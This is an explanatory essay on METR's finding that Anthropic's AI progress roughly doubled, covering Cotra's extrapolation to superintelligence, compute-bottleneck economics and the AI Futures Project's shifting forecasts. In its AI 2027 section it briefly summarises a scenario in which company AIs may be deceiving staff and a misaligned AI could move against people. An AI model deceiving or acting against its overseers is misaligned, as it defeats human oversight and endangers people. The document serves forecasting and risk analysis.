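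METR called this guess substantially uncertain. METR lacked decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Some employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold in informal Slack polls, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. Another reason to discount such answers is that, in a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

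METR, which saw the compute data, was much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has used more computing power for training every year, and this has surely made its models better, but compute could explain the steeper line only if its growth rate had risen. If, to use invented numbers, training compute had grown fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would have added about the same number of points each year.

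Training runs are not the only use of computing power, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power for experiments accounts for much of what METR credits to AI. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers several times more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase research compute by the same factor, because otherwise the extra ideas would have to wait for compute. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting progress and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% gives 44% for AI.

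Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, so 44% is hardly more certain than 80%. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given it more experiments worth running, then AI caused all of that increase in the ordinary sense. The split between AI and chips matters more for predicting future progress, because an acceleration that needs ever more chips can stall when the supply runs out.

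The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more basic challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, where the writer discussed METR's findings in November 2026. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

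METR had partly conceded this point. It thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and its 80% refers only to October 2026. On that account, other causes made the line steeper, and AI then kept it steep as their effect faded. This is possible, but it requires one cause to replace another without changing the slope much, whereas the catching-up explanation needs only one cause. METR did see far more evidence than the graph, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. But even some insiders with access to such evidence disagree with METR. dprkay noticed that one of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but that explanation is redacted.

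### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures on automation show AI's role more directly. The company estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, the figure Chan and colleagues cited.

A rough calculation converts the share of work that Claude led into a speed-up. If that work would have taken 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, staff can do the same total work in 74% of the time, which makes them about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and runs experiments that nobody would have had time for. It could be smaller if Claude mostly leads the easier work, or if people spend hours checking the results.

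Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the value of a line, because coding agents can write more code than a task needs.

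According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits the 26% if Claude mainly leads less important work. It also means that if AI did cause most of the doubling, it did so while people were still making the most important decisions.

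METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the doubts that Chan and colleagues had raised about computing power for experiments, but outsiders can't easily assess it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, a decision Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR may also have missed an obstacle. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's projection rests on only a few months of data, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest.

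### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had estimated the acceleration itself before METR finished. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had also read the private version, and Brinsa compared the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

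The public version described the figure as "less than 2". That was accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but few readers would have guessed it was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The number two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company sets out which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it plans to do about them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways for the company to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, "dramatic acceleration", has several parts:

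- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace.
- That pace is double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

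METR's 2x does not automatically meet this definition. METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest period without AI's help. If some months in METR's baseline were unusually slow, as METR says is possible, the policy's measure would be lower. However, the policy is less strict about causes, requiring only that AI plausibly contributed a substantial part, so even Tadepalli's 44% might be enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

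METR itself was more cautious about the summer. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

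METR had been more critical of the previous edition, the February risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. The dispute in the autumn was about this possibility.

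Anthropic's position then changed quickly, and the change appeared in an unlikely place. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
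| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based its determination of 10 November on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from its current models. One day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only a single model. Outsiders cannot assess the determination, because Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expects from them, or give a date. Anthropic's forecasts of their performance are among the material it barred METR from publishing.

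A company has a sensible reason to act on expectations, because a benchmark score shows how good a model is only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for the scores will always find out late. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Telling investors that progress is accelerating makes the company look valuable, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan. But a company can face legal trouble for misleading statements in such a filing, and companies don't typically court investors by saying they have crossed their own warning line. The determination probably reflects what Anthropic's leadership believes, but investors and regulators cannot see why they believe it.

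### Reasons to doubt the doubling

AECI includes only tasks with clear, checkable answers. Much of a research company's work has no such answers, such as deciding which of twenty plausible ideas deserves a month of computing time. METR restricts its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and regards the link to wider abilities as uncertain. News reports usually omit that restriction. For example, an Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

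The index overstates the acceleration if Anthropic has tuned its recent models to the benchmarks more than its older ones, and METR lists such overfitting among the ways it could be wrong. The index can also miss real gains. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's review of the August risk report, compares Anthropic's released models with an unreleased one called Model 2. On AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The second result is more relevant to concerns about AI taking over AI research.

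Measurement is also becoming harder. In the formula for the Epoch index, a model far above a benchmark's difficulty scores close to 100%, and further improvement barely raises its score. Raising a(C − D) from 0 to 1 lifts the expected score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain that a few badly worded questions could hide. METR noted that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, reported that publicly available models' abilities relevant to AI research were also advancing fast and getting harder to measure.

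METR's evidence against a one-time jump in Anthropic's scores comes from unreleased models, which continue the steeper trend after the first Mythos model. By Mowshowitz's account, including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9x. He concedes that someone looking only at the published models could argue that scores jumped once, when the first Mythos model arrived, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. A single jump might come from one good idea or one very large model, and it would not imply that progress is self-reinforcing.

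dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a middle position also fits. In one version there is a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In another, which allows ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model, the slope is 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay's own guess is that the pace is now about 2x but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data can't choose between these versions. They all contain an acceleration, however, and the version without one fails only because of models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

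Many specialists did not expect the result. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. That makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. Greenblatt may still have been right, because METR would not be surprised by a 1.3x speedup, which is the top of his range. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and he thought that people who were had not been listening, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier.

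METR's assessment also covers only Anthropic, so its figure cannot be applied to the whole industry. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic's rate of improvement could have doubled without the best AI in the world improving twice as fast as before. This is only limited reassurance about an intelligence explosion, because an explosion needs to start at only one company, and nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI.

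The redactions are the hardest problem because they affect every other one. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that this makes the public rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. METR said the redacted evidence was the more informative part, but also that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's, who had seen everything, were significantly uncertain about it.

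Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help rival developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, and people who fear a race should share it, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But redaction lets the company under examination decide which evidence the public sees. METR can object, and did, but it noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that members of Congress should ask to see the full report.

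## Ajeya Cotra's argument from doubled progress to superintelligence within a year

On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, Ajeya Cotra argued in a post that if the pace of progress had doubled, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. She considered METR's report the most important news about AI risk in about two years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

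Cotra wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. She based her argument on METR's public figure of about 2x and some standard economics, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Capability therefore grows at the rate c + s, where c is the growth rate of training compute and s is the growth rate of software. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so c stays where it was and software has to supply all the extra growth. If software now grows k times as fast as before, then

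c + ks = 2(c + s), which gives k = 2 + c/s

Software must grow 2.5 times as fast as before if training compute used to contribute half as much as software (c/s = 0.5), and three times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra gives a range of 2.5x to 3x but uses 2x to 3x afterward, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step goes from software to people. Researchers improve algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the tests use computing power. Economists describe such a combination with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Cotra uses a simple and very common one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

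research effort = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a sets how much labour contributes to research effort. If labour and experiment compute count equally, a is 1/2, and doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only √2, or about 1.4. Multiplying research effort by k through labour alone then takes k² times as much labour, so Cotra's 2x to 3x for software corresponds to 4x to 9x for labour.

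That range is what it would take to double progress at the start. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and a company that moves faster runs out of them sooner. In the past, hiring and new chips made up for the growing difficulty. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose research effort must rise by 50% for every year's worth of ordinary software progress, or the pace drops. Six months at 2.5 times the old pace produces fifteen months' worth of progress, nine more than usual. Research effort must then rise by another factor of 1.36, which requires 1.84 times as much labour. The labour uplift the company needs would therefore grow from 6.25x at the start to 11.5x after six months and about 21x after a full year.

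Cotra settles on about 10x and calls the figure very uncertain. She means that it is as if researchers had ten working days for every calendar day. This is more than they would gain from nine extra colleagues each, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup through hiring, however many people it added.

Small changes to the inputs greatly change the result. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x or 3x. The same calculation gives a starting labour uplift of 2.1x to 2.6x for 1.3x, and 16x to 25x for 3x. The exponent matters as much. Ryan Greenblatt had done a similar calculation in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He attributed about two-thirds of progress to algorithms, used a labour exponent of 0.55, and found that doubling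 the pace of progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3x. He also thought exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and those give 3.7x and 21x. By his account, the AI Futures Project's model gives about 8x. Anthropic's estimate at the time was about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x its staff were reporting. Greenblatt thought that estimate was far too high.

In all these versions, researchers have sped up by more than progress has. This conclusion assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate, which METR's finding about training compute does not cover. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand experiment compute faster. If experiment compute and labour had both risen 2.5 times beyond their old trends, research effort would also have risen 2.5 times, which would account for the measured doubling without researchers working six or ten times as fast.

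### The twelvefold speed-up that staff report

Cotra wrote that her figure of 10x "lines up surprisingly well" with the roughly 12x that Anthropic staff report informally. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because her method could easily have produced 4x or 20x, and staff may have had a different quantity in mind.

Greenblatt separates several meanings of "uplift". Cotra's argument depends on the one he calls serial labour acceleration, in which everyone does everything faster, including thinking and meetings. A person answering a quick poll may instead consider how long last week's work would have taken without AI, which gives a bigger number because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend a four-hour morning getting Claude to build a dashboard that would have taken her two weeks by hand. She has sped up that task twentyfold,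 but if the dashboard saves her only an hour, her research is three hours behind.

People can also be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa recalls that it had in fact made them about 20% slower, though he attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies at Anthropic. The models of early 2025 were also far weaker, so the trial shows that people can misjudge AI's effect on their speed, but not how much AI helps in late 2026.

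When METR tried again later in 2025, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to a METR notice quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The people who gained most from AI had presumably dropped out, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The refusals suggest that AI had become much more useful, or at least much more pleasant to work with, but they don't measure the change.

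In its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR looked more closely at the seven respondents who had put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could see the public results of two of them and was confident that they were exaggerating. Two more claims looked doubtful, and two respondents gave too little information to judge. The remaining person did seem to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

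The trend in Anthropic's figures may still be informative. The LessWrong commenter wunan relayed a median self-report of 2x among heavy users of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The figure was 4x for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and about 12x by the autumn. In April, Greenblatt's best estimate of the true uplift was about 1.55x when staff reported 4x, and he believed that well-informed employees were closer to his number than to the survey's. If staff exaggerated by the same ratio in the autumn, the true uplift was between 4x and 5x, which might be enough to double the pace at first but is well short of 10x.

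Actual output also suggests a smaller figure, at least for the spring. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. With eight times as much code and no gain elsewhere, the Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8x. He lowered this to around 2.5x, and to roughly 2x if AI writes much wordier code than people. His estimate leaves out any gains outside coding and predates the models Anthropic was using in October.

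A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with the 26% of research and development that Claude led in August. Even if that work took none of the staff's time, they would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. That is a large speedup to expect from AI help with tasks that include choosing experiments and discussing results.

Someone who distrusts all self-reports can still accept Cotra's derivation, which doesn't use them. It would simply lose its best-known piece of outside support.

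### How the acceleration could compound

Even a tenfold uplift today would not by itself show that superintelligence will arrive within a year. Cotra expects by default that better AI will speed up researchers further, which will bring still better AI sooner. This loop can produce a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning one on a fixed stock of chips, only if each doubling of research input more than doubles software quality. This condition is written as r > 1, where r is the returns to research effort.

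The reason is easiest to see once AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles its research input. The doublings speed up if that extra input yields more than one further doubling of software efficiency, and slow down if it yields less.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, turned this into a toy model with Daniel Eth in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In simplified form, each doubling of software takes

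2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table follows two runs, one with r at 1.5 and one with r at 0.75. In both, the first doubling takes three months, which is an invented figure.

| Doubling of software | r = 1.5: months taken | r = 1.5: total months | r = 0.75: months taken | r = 0.75: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
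| 3rd | 1.9 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| 5th | 1.2 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 25.1 |
| 6th | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 34.6 |
| 10th | 0.4 | 13.1 | 24.0 | 104.8 |

After one year, the software is 128 times as efficient as at the start in the run with r at 1.5, and eight times as efficient in the run with r at 0.75. In theory, the faster run fits any number of doublings into less than fifteen months. In the slower run, the software keeps improving, but the tenth doubling alone takes two years.

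Lifland and colleagues used Davidson's toy model in their November forecast and got superintelligence in around a year, conditional on a software-only explosion. The result depends mostly on that condition. The timing also varies greatly across the central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the first doubling takes three months in both cases, every doubling happens within eleven months when r is 1.9, but software doubles only four times in the first year when r is 1.2. An explosion may still follow in the second case, but it does not follow that superintelligence would arrive within a year.

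The estimates of r are uncertain. Patel reports that earlier work by Ege Erdil and others found that r could be above 1, though the evidence was mixed, and that Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The toy model also starts from full automation, which Anthropic has not reached. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) covers the period before that point and distinguishes two effects of better technology, which are more AI research work from each chip and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. A million copies of an AI that is bad at choosing experiments will not choose good ones. If people still have to do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, and nothing can replace that tenth, total uplift can never exceed 10x however many copies the company runs. The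 human share therefore has to keep shrinking for the acceleration to continue. Chan and colleagues cite indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but whether it will advance that quickly remains open.

Software that is 128 times as efficient can run 128 times as many copies of today's AI, but Good's argument was about machines cleverer than people. To reach superintelligence, capability has to keep rising with effective compute. It has done so for years, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at the level of a good human researcher. But nobody knows how many doublings separate the models of late 2026 from superintelligence, so a toy model that counts doublings can't predict when it will arrive without a guess at that number.

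### Whether computing power would stop it

The toy model leaves out experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model with labour as its only input overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need.

At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. Halving the growth of compute then also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The assumption rules out a software-only explosion, which is why the paper calls it contestable.

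The truth is presumably somewhere between these two, and economists describe where with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. When σ is below 1, extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ is exactly 1, so Cotra's square rule holds only there. For other values, with labour and compute still weighted equally,

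research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table shows the labour needed, under this formula, to speed up software progress by 2.5x or 3x when experiment compute stays on its old trend.

| σ | Labour needed for 2.5x | Labour needed for 3x | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.5x | 5.8x | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 6.25x | 9x | No limit |
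| 0.8 | 8.2x | 13.7x | 16x |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 2x |

How easily compute and labour substitute for each other affects Cotra's two conclusions in opposite ways. Poorer substitution means that researchers must already have sped up more to account for the doubling METR measured, but it also makes an explosion less likely, because the acceleration will run out sooner. At σ = 0.5, AI labour alone could not have caused the doubling, so anyone who believes in a value that low has to explain METR's result in some other way, such as faster growth in experiment compute.

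The first value in the table is an empirical estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, the two must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ at 2.58.

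In a second version, they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

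So the same data support either a software-only explosion or its near-impossibility, depending on what researchers need from an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the pessimistic estimate in particular, since it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. However, allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

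Neither estimate covers a period in which AI did much of the research. Researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to large models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless AI does it better than people. An AI that could learn from a tiny experiment what a person learns from a huge one would ease the bottleneck. METR's redacted finding of no obvious bottleneck is based on more recent data and is some evidence against a severe shortage.

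Whitfill and Wu also find that the condition for an explosion depends on the kind of substitution. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and an explosion requires that improvements become *easier* to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, r above 1.

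The case in between, where σ is exactly 1, is awkward for Cotra. If labour has an exponent of 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only about 1.4, so r has to exceed 2 for a software-only explosion. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 all fall short. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, r has to exceed about 1.8, which only the top of the range does. The assumption that makes a doubled pace imply a large labour uplift therefore also makes it harder for that uplift to compound on a fixed stock of chips. One possible answer is that better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, which a count of copies leaves out.

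Davidson has since examined another objection to his own side, which is that some algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which an improvement yields a 1.1x gain in a small training run and a 4x gain in one 100,000 times larger. Past software progress may therefore look faster than it would have been if training runs had stayed the same size, as they would in a software-only explosion. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but probably only slightly, because AI companies likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for the size of training runs to change much. This is a guess about company practice, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would test it.

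AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, experiment compute and training compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model.

In reality the stock of chips is growing, and Kwa estimates that compute roughly triples each year. With his exponent of 0.45 for compute, this multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year before AI adds any labour. He also considers a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years and labour uplift reaches 3.5x. The compute would multiply research effort by about 2.6 and the labour would double it, so research would run about five times as fast. Reaching that pace would take only a third of Cotra's labour uplift and no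 software-only explosion, but it would depend on new chips continuing to arrive.

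## Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Cotra's extrapolation is short enough to redo on paper, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use a computer model with many more parts. They have published dated forecasts since April 2025, so readers can compare what the group now says about 2027 with what it said before. Its forecast dates have moved a long way, both earlier and later.

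### The scenario and its year

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming in early 2027 and AI research a few months later. By the third quarter the company contains "a corporation within a corporation" made up entirely of AIs, as Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). When staff find signs that these AIs may be deceiving them, they have to choose between an easy fix and a thorough one, and the story splits into its two endings.

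The year in the title of *AI 2027* refers to the intelligence explosion. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. Alexander said they kept the story set in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because the story would be "annoying to change". Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder (AC), was 2030. Six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo told Douthat that his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027".

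### Later, then sooner

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new one, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. METR's report contradicted that estimate eleven months later.

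By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and brought their TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half. At the time, they based their AC forecasts on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of coding task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Newer models had kept up the fast trend of the previous two years, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

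After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an AC would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. With task length doubling every four months, that moves his forecast a little over six months earlier. So more than a third of the shift in his forecast came from one model changing his mind about what the milestone requires.

The medians moved again in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and then in November:

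| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

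Between August and November, Kokotajlo brought forward his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the harder milestone, by about a year. His dates in the table look similar because they are for different milestones.

Lifland's forecast moved further. In August, his median for an AC was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. An SAR has to do all of a frontier project's coding as well as direct the research, so anyone who thinks an SAR is likely in 2027 must also think an AC is likely by then. His median therefore moved at least two years earlier in twelve weeks.

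Until August, the AI Futures Project's supplementary notes implied that its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development, but some of the authors had been assuming no such slowdown. The group then settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The earlier inconsistency could explain part of any difference between an early date and a later one, though probably not a large part.

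### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* is detailed enough that its predictions can be checked against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they revised the figure to about 75%.

In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, moving full coding automation to late 2027 and the superintelligence at the end of the scenario to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. Accounting for that moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

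The average combines very uneven results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. AI's speed-up of software research was also behind the prediction, mostly because the forecasters had come to think it was smaller in early 2025 than they first believed.

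The averaging method also affects the result. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the range was 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and method. The group had also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the evaluation as out of date, which may explain some of the apparent catching up.

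Other parts of the scenario had clearly not happened. The scenario has China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of that. Its least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, though the group wondered whether it had chosen a bad survey to measure this.

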